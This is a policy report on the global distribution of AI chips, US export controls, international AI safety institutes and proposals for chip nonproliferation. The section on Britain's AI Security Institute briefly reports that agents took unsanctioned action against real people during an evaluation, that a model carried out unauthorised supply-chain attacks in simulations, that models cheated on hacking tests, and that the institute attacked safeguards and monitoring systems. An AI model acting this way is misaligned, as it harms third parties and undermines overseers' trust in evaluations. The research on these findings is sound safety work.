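Bangladesh's shortage of GPUs had causes other than US licensing, but US law has kept the best chips from buyers in China since 2022. Judging which case is more typical requires knowing where the chips are, and nobody has a complete count. Cloud companies keep the number of chips at each site secret, so researchers rely on proxies such as the places where customers can rent chips, the clusters that owners have announced, or the shipments in customs records.

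### Counting cloud regions

Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, made the first world map of AI chips that the public can rent. In October 2023 they looked up every cloud region of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres near one city, and customers choose which region runs their work. The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the Nvidia chips on the team's list. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22.

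Chip quality varied more than the number of regions. Only nine regions offered the H100, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Most Chinese regions with GPUs had the V100, which Nvidia launched in 2017.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues call a country "Compute North" if it hosts chips suited to training AI models, and "Compute South" if its chips are better suited to running finished ones. A "Compute Desert" has no public cloud GPUs. If the A100 is the weakest chip that counts for training, their country table lists 17 places in the North and 13 in the South. The South includes Brazil, Malaysia and South Africa, but also Switzerland and Taiwan. Kenya is a Compute Desert, and so are Norway, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which had cloud regions without GPUs.

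These classes are too strict for safety research, most of which does not involve training large models from scratch. The OECD, which now collects similar data automatically, rates the V100 as good enough for fine-tuning. It puts the A40, which was used in one of the cheaper interpretability studies, in the same top class as the H100. A researcher in a Compute South country might therefore find enough compute nearby for a small project.

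A bigger weakness of the census, shared by the OECD's data, is that it counts a region with eight H100s the same as one with 8,000. None of the ten experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would give numbers, but they generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given type, so a count of chips would probably show a larger American lead. The census also leaves out Google's own chips, smaller cloud companies and private clusters.

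### Counting clusters and shipments

Epoch AI added up the performance of the GPU clusters it could identify. In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the total and China 15%, while Germany, Japan and France had marginal shares. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and China discloses little.

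Epoch AI's newest estimate, from October 2026, uses customs records. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. A Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, explains that the method relies on the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan. It adds that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. The report wrongly calls Epoch AI a University of Washington institute, but its main figures match Epoch AI's own. Dividing each group's share of performance by its share of chips gives:

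- China: 10 ÷ 18 = 0.56
- everyone else: 90 ÷ 82 = 1.10

The average AI chip in China is therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The 15% and 10% estimates use different methods, so the drop does not mean that China lost ground.

Smuggling makes customs records less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's compute. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A count based only on Malaysia's records could therefore include servers that are now in China.

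Estimates of the world total also differ widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that just over 60 large sites, some still under construction in July 2026, represent 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the total, which implies a total of about 44 million. Timing may explain much of the difference. If Stanford's figure is for the end of 2025, the same growth rate would have brought the total to about 34 million by July 2026. The remaining gap of about 10 million is far larger than most countries' entire stock of chips.

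The Sovereign AI Index, run by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. It began in April 2026 with 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. By August it had 185, and CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* found that the UAE and Japan accounted for nearly two thirds of the disclosed investment. The investment figures combine early announcements, signed contracts and money already spent, so they are better evidence of governments' ambitions than of installed chips.

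CNAS also says that 90% of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, a figure that Woodward and Rogoyski repeat. Both rely on Epoch AI's 2025 cluster data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 82%.

### Location, ownership and use

A chip's location does not determine who owns it or who may use it. The Oxford researchers' later paper on "compute sovereignty", which a Chinese document site lists as *人工智能计算主权*, separates three questions: how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. It covers nine cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. The Decoder reported that these providers had AI data centres in only 32 countries, and that American companies ran 87 of the sites, Chinese companies 39 and European companies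 six. Europe's role is smaller when measured by ownership than by location. In the 2023 census, European Union countries hosted 11 of the 101 GPU regions, but none of the six providers in that census was European.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, make the same distinction for the whole AI industry. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the supply chain but find only one on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, they find one position held by its companies and four on its territory. They warn that neither kind of link by itself gives a government control.

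Who uses the chips is harder to map. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's cluster data, notes that many of the systems are available remotely, so their location may not determine who uses them. Epoch AI's ownership data have a similar limit, because most frontier AI developers train and run their models on chips that belong to someone else. If a Kenyan nonprofit rents 64 H100s in Frankfurt, the chips count toward Germany's total by location and perhaps America's by ownership, but not toward Kenya's by either measure.

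Each kind of map suits a different purpose. A government that hosts a data centre can tax it, inspect it and require it to work with local partners. The owner can set prices and turn customers away. A safety researcher needs the right to use the chips at an affordable price, which none of these maps measures.

### Did the Diffusion Rule cause the gap?

The Diffusion Rule cannot have caused the 2025 distribution by blocking sales, because BIS never enforced it. It also came too late to influence where most of the existing data centres were built. *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that a large AI data centre in the United States takes about 24 months from approval to first operation. A typical site that opened in May 2025, the date of Epoch AI's cluster count, would have received approval around May 2023, 20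 months before the rule appeared. The first phase of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, took only 13 months, but even at that speed a site that opened in May 2025 would have started in April 2024, before the rule appeared.

The rule may still have affected planning. A company choosing a data centre site in early 2025 had to consider that Malaysia or Kenya might be limited to 50,000 H100s under ordinary licences, and might have chosen Japan or Norway instead. On the Carnegie timetable, most such data centres would open in 2027 or later, so the effect would not show up in current counts.

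The older controls did affect China. Lehdonvirta and colleagues call them an obvious explanation for the shortage of newer chips in Chinese cloud regions. If China's chips were as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, its 18% of the world's chips would supply 18% of the compute instead of 10%. The controls' effect could be larger than this difference, since Chinese buyers would probably have bought more chips without them. It could also be smaller, because China might have used some slower domestic chips anyway to support its own industry.

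The controls explain much less of the gap outside China. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that the controls cannot explain why cloud regions in other countries have older chips. The controls were extended to more countries only in the month of the census, so the extension had hardly had time to affect the results.

### Comparing countries

The table shows five countries' positions under US law, what they had, and what they have built or planned since. The second column refers to buyers without a Chinese parent company.

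| Country | Licence needed in practice, late 2023 to November 2026 | Cloud regions with GPUs, October 2023 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | No | 0 | A share of 12,000 Nvidia GPUs planned for five African countries |
| Malaysia | No | 1, with V100s | Several-hundred-megawatt data centres planned |
| UAE | Yes | 0 | More than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs in one government cloud |
| Germany | No | 2 | About 42 months to build a large data centre |
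| South Korea | No | 4 | No major AI cluster publicly known in mid-2026 |

Kenya and Malaysia are the most useful pair to compare because US law treated buyers in both countries the same way until November 2026. US restrictions on buyers therefore cannot explain why Malaysia attracted so much more investment than Kenya.

African projects are small and recent. Computer Weekly reports that Cassava Technologies is placing 12,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. If each counts as one H100, they amount to 0.07% of Stanford's world total. All 12,000 would have fitted within the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a single country. The first Sub-Saharan compute projects that CNAS (2026) recorded, in Ghana and South Africa, date from the first half of 2026.

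The evidence on how many chips Malaysia has is weaker. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* mentions plans for data centres of several hundred megawatts there, but they may not be built. OpenAI's Abilene site ran about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts at the end of 2025, so a Malaysian site with 50% more power could hold about 150,000.

US rules may even have increased compute in Malaysia. Chinese companies' demand for rented chips abroad gave data centre companies a reason to build in nearby countries, and smugglers had a reason to route servers through Malaysia. It is not known how much of Malaysia's growth came from either source, but a simple comparison of restricted and unrestricted countries would miss both effects.

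The UAE is a weaker counterexample than it seems. CNAS lists an operational cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, so licensing did not prevent construction. But licensing may have delayed the project or made it smaller, and a country with less money and influence in Washington might not have obtained the same approvals.

Germany and South Korea needed no licences, but they have little of the world's AI compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the whole European Union's share below 5%. These countries are also rich, so neither licensing rules nor a lack of money is enough to explain their small share.

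### Electricity, demand and money

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that the time needed to get it running affected its value more than any other supply-side factor. A one-year delay reduced the lifetime value of an American site, about $10 billion, by $543 million, while doubling its electricity price reduced it by $441 million. The UAE was fastest at 22 months, partly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritise AI projects. South Korea took 40 months and Germany 42.

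Demand mattered even more. A 5% rise in revenue increased the data centre's value by 8.5%, or about $850 million, while moving it from the United States to the UAE added 3.5%. This helps explain why cloud companies build near high-spending customers and may pass over a country with few such customers, even if it has cheap power and no export restrictions.

The model cannot rank export controls against these causes because it does not include them. It also omits Malaysia and every African country, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues say their figures are tentative. They do cite grid connection waits of under three years in Malaysia, up to seven in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands, which is consistent with Malaysia's faster growth.

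Waiting for a grid connection is much less of a problem for a university. Even at the Abilene site's rate of about two kilowatts per chip, 64 chips need only about 130 kilowatts. The electricity to run them all year would cost about $84,000 at 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, Carnegie's estimate for the United States. Buying the chips at $20,000 each would cost $1.28 million, so the purchase price is the greater obstacle.

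Low wages and cheap land do little to lower the cost of building a data centre in a poor country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80% of a data centre's capital cost, and its price is similar worldwide. Halving all the other capital costs would reduce the total by only about 10%.

Exchange rates add a risk that American universities do not face. CNAS reports that the University of Cape Town has a grant of 71 million rand, about $4.2 million, for a shared research cluster. The whole grant would buy 210 H100s at $20,000 each, or about 190 if the dollar cost 10% more in rand. A delay between winning a grant and placing an order could therefore leave a laboratory with fewer chips even if export law stayed the same. This is only an illustration, since none of the counts measures how much computing power laboratories have lost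 to currency movements.

Chip shortages also give manufacturers good reason to serve their largest customers first, such as the big American cloud companies. Woodward and Rogoyski point to shortages of memory chips as well as GPUs. One expert whom Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed assumed that almost all new GPUs go to North American regions first. A university elsewhere might then wait longer for its order even if it needs no licence.

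The evidence points mainly to demand and construction speed as causes of the gap in large data centres outside China, and mainly to a lack of money as the cause for universities. Academics' reports of shortage also suggest that money is the main constraint. No study has modelled these causes together with the export rules, so there is no sound basis for estimating what share of the gap the rules explain.

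### Why national totals are a poor guide to safety research

Singapore had five cloud regions with GPUs in October 2023, more than any country except China and the United States. Germany and Britain had two each. All six providers in the census were American or Chinese, so foreign companies controlled all five of Singapore's regions. A Singaporean interpretability group could rent those chips on the same terms as other customers, with no special claim to them. A nearby data centre might help if the group could not send its data abroad, but the group would still need money to rent the chips, however many Singapore had.

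The November 2026 rule could widen this difference, because it exempts American cloud companies but not Singaporean universities. So Singapore's total could keep growing while its universities wait for chips they want to buy.

A low national total can be just as misleading, because it does not show whether safety researchers can use the chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list South Korea among the allies without a major publicly known AI cluster. Yet according to CNAS, the Korean company SK Telecom trained a government-backed model on up to 1,536 H200s for about 73 days. That is 12 times as many chips as O'Brien and colleagues used for each model. South Korea has few chips by the standards of frontier training, but it has enough for almost any safety experiment a university could afford.

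### What data would isolate the effect

BIS could help most by publishing the number of licence applications from universities, nonprofits, government bodies and companies, with the order size, outcome and waiting time for each. Counting only refusals would understate the rules' effect, because some universities would withdraw their applications and others would never apply. Researchers could survey laboratories and their suppliers about which orders they had given up and why.

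Researchers could also compare price changes before and after 19 November 2026 in the five newly listed countries with those in similar countries that still need no licence. Suppose the price of an eight-chip server rose by 15% in Singapore and by 10% in the comparison countries. The estimated effect of the rule would be the difference, 5 percentage points, since a global shortage would have raised prices in both groups. Buyers who hurried to order before the rule took effect could distort the result, so the comparison should start several months earlier. It should include purchase prices as well as cloud prices, because American cloud companies are exempt and their rental prices may hardly change.

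The exemption for American companies also allows a comparison within a single country. An American company's laboratory in Singapore and a local university share an electricity grid and face the same chip shortage, but only the university needs a licence. If both order 64 chips in the same month, the difference in delivery time is partly due to the rule. Suppliers may also favour the company because it is a better customer, so researchers would need to compare the two kinds of buyer using delivery times from before November as well. BIS handles the licence applications and will receive the reports on exempt sales, so it should soon have much of the data for this comparison.

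## Safety institutes and research groups outside the leading countries

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is part of Nanyang Technological University, so a supplier now needs a US licence to sell it advanced chips. The institute belongs to an international network of safety institutes and helped lead the network's first three joint tests of AI models. Several institutes in countries whose buyers have never needed a licence had smaller roles in those tests. Comparing the members gives some idea of how much a safety institute's work depends on the right to buy chips.

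### The network's ten members

Governments founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members meeting in San Diego renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members. The table also includes India and China, which are not members but have set up their own bodies.

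| Member | Tier in the Diffusion Rule | Chip licence needed now | Resources and model access | Part in joint work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Top | No | £66m a year, over 100 technical staff, national supercomputers, voluntary access before release | Helped lead the first three tests |
| United States | Top | No | Voluntary access before release | Helped lead the 2024 pilot |
| Canada | Top | No | C$50m over five years, announced in 2024 | Tests, guidance on what to publish |
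| Australia | Top | No | A$29.9m, announced in 2025 | Tests, with a national research agency |
| France | Top | No | Draws on existing public bodies | Tests, guidance on small budgets |
| Japan | Top | No | Part of a government IT agency | Helped lead the second and third tests |
| South Korea | Top | No | Part of a state research institute | Tests |
| European Union | Ten countries top, 17 middle | No | Part of the European Commission | Tests, including hacking |
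| Kenya | Middle | No | Unclear | Tests |
| Singapore | Middle | Yes | Part of a university | Helped lead the first three tests |
| India (not a member) | Middle | No | University partners, subsidised national GPUs | None |
| China (not a member) | Bottom | Yes | An association of existing bodies | None |

The new licences affect only one of the institutes that run the network's tests, because Singapore is the only member that needs one. The other four countries that the November 2026 rule added, including Brazil, don't belong to the network, and the other nine members were outside Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 in 2025.

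The budgets are hard to compare because most of these sums are what governments promised at launch rather than what the institutes have spent. Even so, the differences are large. Canada's C$50 million comes to about £5.5 million a year, a twelfth of the British budget. Australia's entire A$29.9 million is worth about £15 million, less than Britain spends in three months.

### How Britain tests American models before their release

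Britain's AISI has no power to make a company hand over a model. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that it relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. Yet its parent ministry, DSIT, reports that AISI has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major developers.

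By February 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing models before their release and had recruited 23 researchers in about four months, according to its own record of its work. Two months later it signed an agreement with its American counterpart to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff, so its first access did not depend on that agreement. The two institutes then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024.

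Companies also benefit from working with AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. In February 2026, AISI published an automated method for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended models, and in July it described how it was attacking the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. Companies plausibly cooperate because they would rather learn of such weaknesses from a government laboratory than from criminals, but they have not published their reasons in enough detail to confirm this.

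This kind of work requires people who could earn more at AI companies. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The technical staff grew from about 30 in May 2024 to more than 100. AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year on its undated AI Security Institute profile page. That is up to £660,000 per technical employee, although the money also covers policy staff, grants and computing. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute. If spread over three years, this would raise the annual budget by about 60%.

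AISI also has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares the programme with other British researchers, so the figure is a poor guide to how many chips its staff can use on a given day. The programme includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. That is more than 40 times as many chips as O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their filtered models.

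An evaluator's budget affects what it finds. In mid-2026 AISI showed that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". An institute that can afford only short runs may therefore conclude that a model cannot break into a network when a longer run would have succeeded. AISI has since released a free tool, optstop, that ends a test once the estimate is precise enough. This helps a small institute avoid wasting computing, but it doesn't reduce the amount needed for a long hacking attempt.

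Dangerous tests also need engineers who can contain them. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at AISI took what the institute called "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and then changed the security of its testing systems. It lost control of the test despite having more than 100 technical staff, which gives a team of ten good reason to leave the riskiest tests to others.

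AISI listed about 40 blog posts between February and October 2026. Some only announce partnerships, but many report experiments. In September, for example, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks slip harmful code into software that others rely on. In July it reported that models had cheated in every one of its tests of hacking ability.

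None of these resources guarantees access. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and, as far as is known, was not backed by an export licence. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. AISI published its GPT-6 Astra study during that time, so the request did not stop all its work on American models, but Britain's place in the top tier for chips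 did not prevent the interruption.

The British government may be finding other ways to secure access. HM Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new AI Biosecurity Lab with up to £200 million in model credits, about three times AISI's annual budget. Credits pay for using a model, but do not by themselves entitle anyone to test it before release.

### What the joint tests measured

The network's joint tests are the best evidence of what the smaller institutes can do. The first was a pilot before the network's opening meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes it as a proof of concept led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on its academic knowledge, its command of several languages, and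 whether it invented facts when summarising a text.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris that February. It examined whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English and whether an AI judge scores the replies as a human would. The institutes used two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, and about 6,000 translated prompts. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass the safeguards. How well the safeguards worked depended on the language and the type of harm, and the AI judges were more reliable in some languages than in others.

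*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants, and does not list the United States. Australia drew on researchers at Data61, the digital research arm of its national science agency.

In the third test, published in July 2025, the institutes moved from testing chatbots to testing agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan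 as a co-leader.

The agents did badly, behaving safely in about 40% of cases in English, only slightly better than the average across languages. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with a best of about 99% in the earlier test of conversations. The AI Security Institute warns that the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the drop suggests that agents are harder to make safe but doesn't measure how much harder. The institutes cared more about working out how to test agents than about ranking the two models.

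The first two exercises needed few chips. Gemma 2 27B fits on one H100, Mistral Large needs at least four, and Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 11. Even twice as many chips would be less than 3% of the Diffusion Rule's annual allowance for small orders. A participant could also have paid a cloud company to run the models.

The network has since turned from joint tests to written guidance. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, it completed its first best-practice document, which covers how to choose a benchmark, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and find faults in a test run. Members had worked towards consensus on this guidance at a San Diego meeting hosted by the American institute, CAISI. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, says CAISI will use the network to advocate for US interests as well as for sound measurement (NIST, 2026).

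In 2026, Canada argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding material such as questions on chemical and biological weapons. Withholding this material protects the public, but a small institute then cannot rebuild the most sensitive tests from published work and has to persuade a larger institute to share them.

France needs no licence for advanced AI chips, but its national institute, INESIA, lists compute as one of four things evaluators may lack, along with time, access and expertise. It advises them to settle first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. They should then start with a test that takes few resources and go further only if it finds something.

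### Singapore, a capable institute that now needs a licence

Singapore has specialised in work that needs few chips. Besides the language tests, its institute wrote the network's 2026 guidance on testing whole AI systems instead of models alone. A bank's chatbot, for example, consists of a model, instructions, filters and a connection to customer records. The model may refuse to reveal a stranger's balance when an evaluator asks directly, but the chatbot may still leak it by summarising the wrong record.

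The institute recommends that evaluators identify the particular system's risks, build a realistic environment and assemble data that resemble real use. They should then score both the outcome and the steps that led to it, combining fixed rules, AI judges and human judges. In the bank's case, most of the effort goes into creating imitation customer records and scoring carefully. The evaluator can usually leave the model on the bank's or the developer's servers.

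The November 2026 rule should therefore have little effect on the institute's current specialities. It could matter more if Singapore began interpretability research on the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, which needs at least 70 H100s at full precision. The institute could rent the chips, but renting is awkward for tests that use confidential government data or attack methods it does not want on a company's servers.

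A licence would also not give Singapore's institute access to models before their release. The institute would need agreements like AISI's with OpenAI and Anthropic to get that access.

Singapore, a middle-tier country, helped lead all three tests, but buyers there did not yet need a licence for advanced chips. Its record therefore doesn't show how its institute will perform under the new rule.

### Kenya and India, where people and money may matter more

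Kenya was in the same tier as Singapore and has needed no licence before or after November 2026. It took part in the second and third tests but led neither, a difference from Singapore that US chip rules cannot explain.

The language test shows roughly what such work requires. Its 6,000 prompts in ten languages come to about 600 per language, which produce 1,200 replies from two models. If a reviewer needs two minutes per reply, checking the Kiswahili replies takes 40 hours. Renting five H100s, enough to hold both models, costs about $300 a day. A week of a skilled reviewer's time could cost more than that, and the reviewer has to speak Kiswahili and understand why a reply is dangerous. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that Kenya's scarce resource for this kind of test is trained people.

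Kenyan reviewers also contribute language skills that more chips cannot replace. When AI judges are unreliable in a language, only people who speak it can find the errors. A model that refuses to explain how to commit a fraud in English but explains it in Kiswahili endangers Kenyans first, and a laboratory in London or San Francisco might not notice.

It is unclear how many people Kenya employs for this work or how much it spends on them, so a staff shortage is only the most likely explanation for its smaller role. The government may also have chosen to assign its AI specialists to other work.

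India has done more to provide compute. In January 2025 its government announced an AI safety institute that gives projects to universities and other partners. By late 2025 its national AI programme offered about 38,000 GPUs at a subsidised rate of around 65 rupees (roughly $0.75) per GPU-hour. The interpretability study of planning that used 250 GPU-hours would have cost less than $200 at that rate. Indian buyers did not need a licence for advanced chips under the country lists in force in 2025, and the November 2026 rule did not add India to those lists.

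Cheap access to chips has not brought India into the joint tests, even though the second test included Telugu, a language with more than 80 million speakers in India. Joining the network is a diplomatic decision, and an institute outside it may still do good research. India's universities could show this by publishing how many of the subsidised GPU-hours go to safety projects.

### China, where safety research continues in the strictest tier

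Chinese laboratories publish safety research despite facing the strictest chip controls. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework for managing the risks of advanced models. The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of danger, including hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. It judged that none had crossed its most serious thresholds.

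China's counterpart to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in Paris in February 2025. It brings together existing universities and laboratories and represents them abroad. It therefore has no obvious equivalent of AISI's budget or staff, and readers comparing the two would learn more about how the governments organise the work than about how much gets done.

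Developers' practices vary, even within one company. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Moonshot warned in its release notes for Kimi K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and advised users to set explicit limits on what it may do. This disclosure was useful, but K3's safeguards blocked none of the hacking attempts in the British and American assessment.

Moonshot did more with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it released the model in October 2026, it said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data. TNW reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering reduced the gain by about a sixth, and K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

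The weights have been public since November, so anyone can test whether the filtering lasts. In earlier work, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered language models resisted long attempts to restore the missing knowledge, but AISI found that filtering in protein models does not necessarily survive fine-tuning. Moonshot's hacking score alone is not enough to determine which result applies to K3.1 Pro.

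Chinese developers complain about a lack of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Because he was talking about building better models, his remark is evidence that the controls hurt model development, but not that they hurt safety research in particular.

Limits on chip access could affect safety research indirectly. A company with too few chips might give them all to the teams that train models and serve customers, and leave its safety researchers waiting. The effect would depend on how much compute the research needs. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute in O'Brien and colleagues' study, so a shortage of chips is a poor reason to skip it. Comparing a filtered model with an unfiltered one can take far more compute, because it can require training both in full. If Moonshot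 trained two full versions of K3.1 Pro to obtain its two scores, it used scarce compute on a safety question. It may instead have varied only a late stage of training, which would have needed much less.

No public figures show how Chinese developers divide their chips between safety research and other work, so nobody can tell whether a shortage of chips crowds out safety research or whether companies would neglect it anyway. American developers also face commercial pressure to release quickly, even with far more chips, so a thin safety report from a Chinese company doesn't by itself show that export controls are to blame.

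### What best predicts an institute's output

Agreements with developers best predict whether an institute can test unreleased models. The British and American institutes had such agreements by 2024 and published joint results that year. A country's chip tier is a much weaker predictor. Canada, France, Japan and South Korea were in the top tier with Britain, but none has a comparable public record of testing American models before release.

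The number of technical staff is probably the best guide to how much research an institute does. AISI has the largest known staff of the institutes compared here and has run many experiments. Good researchers help an institute secure agreements with developers because they find flaws that developers want to know about. Those agreements in turn attract good researchers by offering early access to models. Both require funding, but Singapore's part in the joint tests suggests that a smaller institute can lead if it picks a subject that larger ones have neglected.

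This comparison is too small to be strong evidence. The network has ten members, and Britain's institute is so much larger than most that it largely determines any apparent relationship between staff and output. Without Britain, there are too few comparable budgets and staff counts to find a relationship at all. It is also unclear which caused which, because the British government may have funded AISI more generously after seeing its results.

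The public record of institutes' work is also uneven. AISI publishes a great deal in English, while an institute that advises ministers in private may appear inactive. Counting blog posts gives a partnership announcement the same weight as a year-long experiment.

Buyers in Singapore have needed a chip licence only since November 2026, so there has been little time for any effect to appear. Japan would be a reasonable comparison over the next two years, because it co-led two of the same tests and its buyers still do not need a licence. If Singapore's institute dropped projects that need its own hardware while Japan's took on more of them, the licence requirement would be a plausible cause, especially if Singapore's staff and budget had stayed the same.

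## Nonproliferation and the concentration of safety expertise

Singapore's universities now need a licence for advanced chips because US officials think chips sold there may end up in China. That worry is part of a wider case for nonproliferation, the view that the world is safer if fewer countries can train the most dangerous AI models. Critics answer that the same policy leaves fewer people able to check those models and concentrates those people in a few places. Much of the dispute is about the number of chips, because a frontier training run takes tens of thousands and safety research rarely takes more than a hundred or so.

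### Chips and uranium

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its Article III forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Belfield would attach a similar condition to chips. Governments would first regulate large training runs at home, for example by requiring companies to report them in advance and assess the risks. An International AI Agency would set common standards and check that governments met them. Chip-producing countries would then sell large quantities of chips only to countries that the agency found compliant, and a country that lost access could regain it.

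In some ways chips suit such a regime better than uranium does. Belfield notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an advanced chip depend on one to three companies. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few governments could start the agreement. Chips also go out of date within a few years, which makes them hard to stockpile.

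Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that governments would have to act before a dangerous model exists, because a few GPUs can run a model that may have taken 10,000 or 100,000 to train, and no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. He would therefore ban training above a set amount of compute and move all large clusters into monitored data centres, but let existing models keep running. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would add limits built into the chips and a global registry of who holds them. They compare the system to income tax, in which the law sets the rate, employers withhold the money and auditors check the accounts afterwards.

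The November 2026 rule has narrower aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to deny companies from arms-embargoed countries the computing power for weapons and espionage, and it listed Singapore because of the risk that chips would be diverted. Under Belfield's agreement, access would depend on how well a country regulates frontier AI, so Singapore's experience in testing models would count in its favour. The agreement would also exempt small quantities of compute, whereas BIS announced no such exemption for the five countries it added.

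The nuclear comparison has weak points too. States without nuclear weapons accepted the NPT partly because it promised them a share in peaceful nuclear technology. Belfield wants his agency to promote research and share benefits in the same way, but BIS offers no such bargain. The IAEA settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding by Belfield's count, and AI governance may not have that long. Model weights can also be copied, unlike enriched uranium, and those of the leading open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive.

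### How many chips go missing

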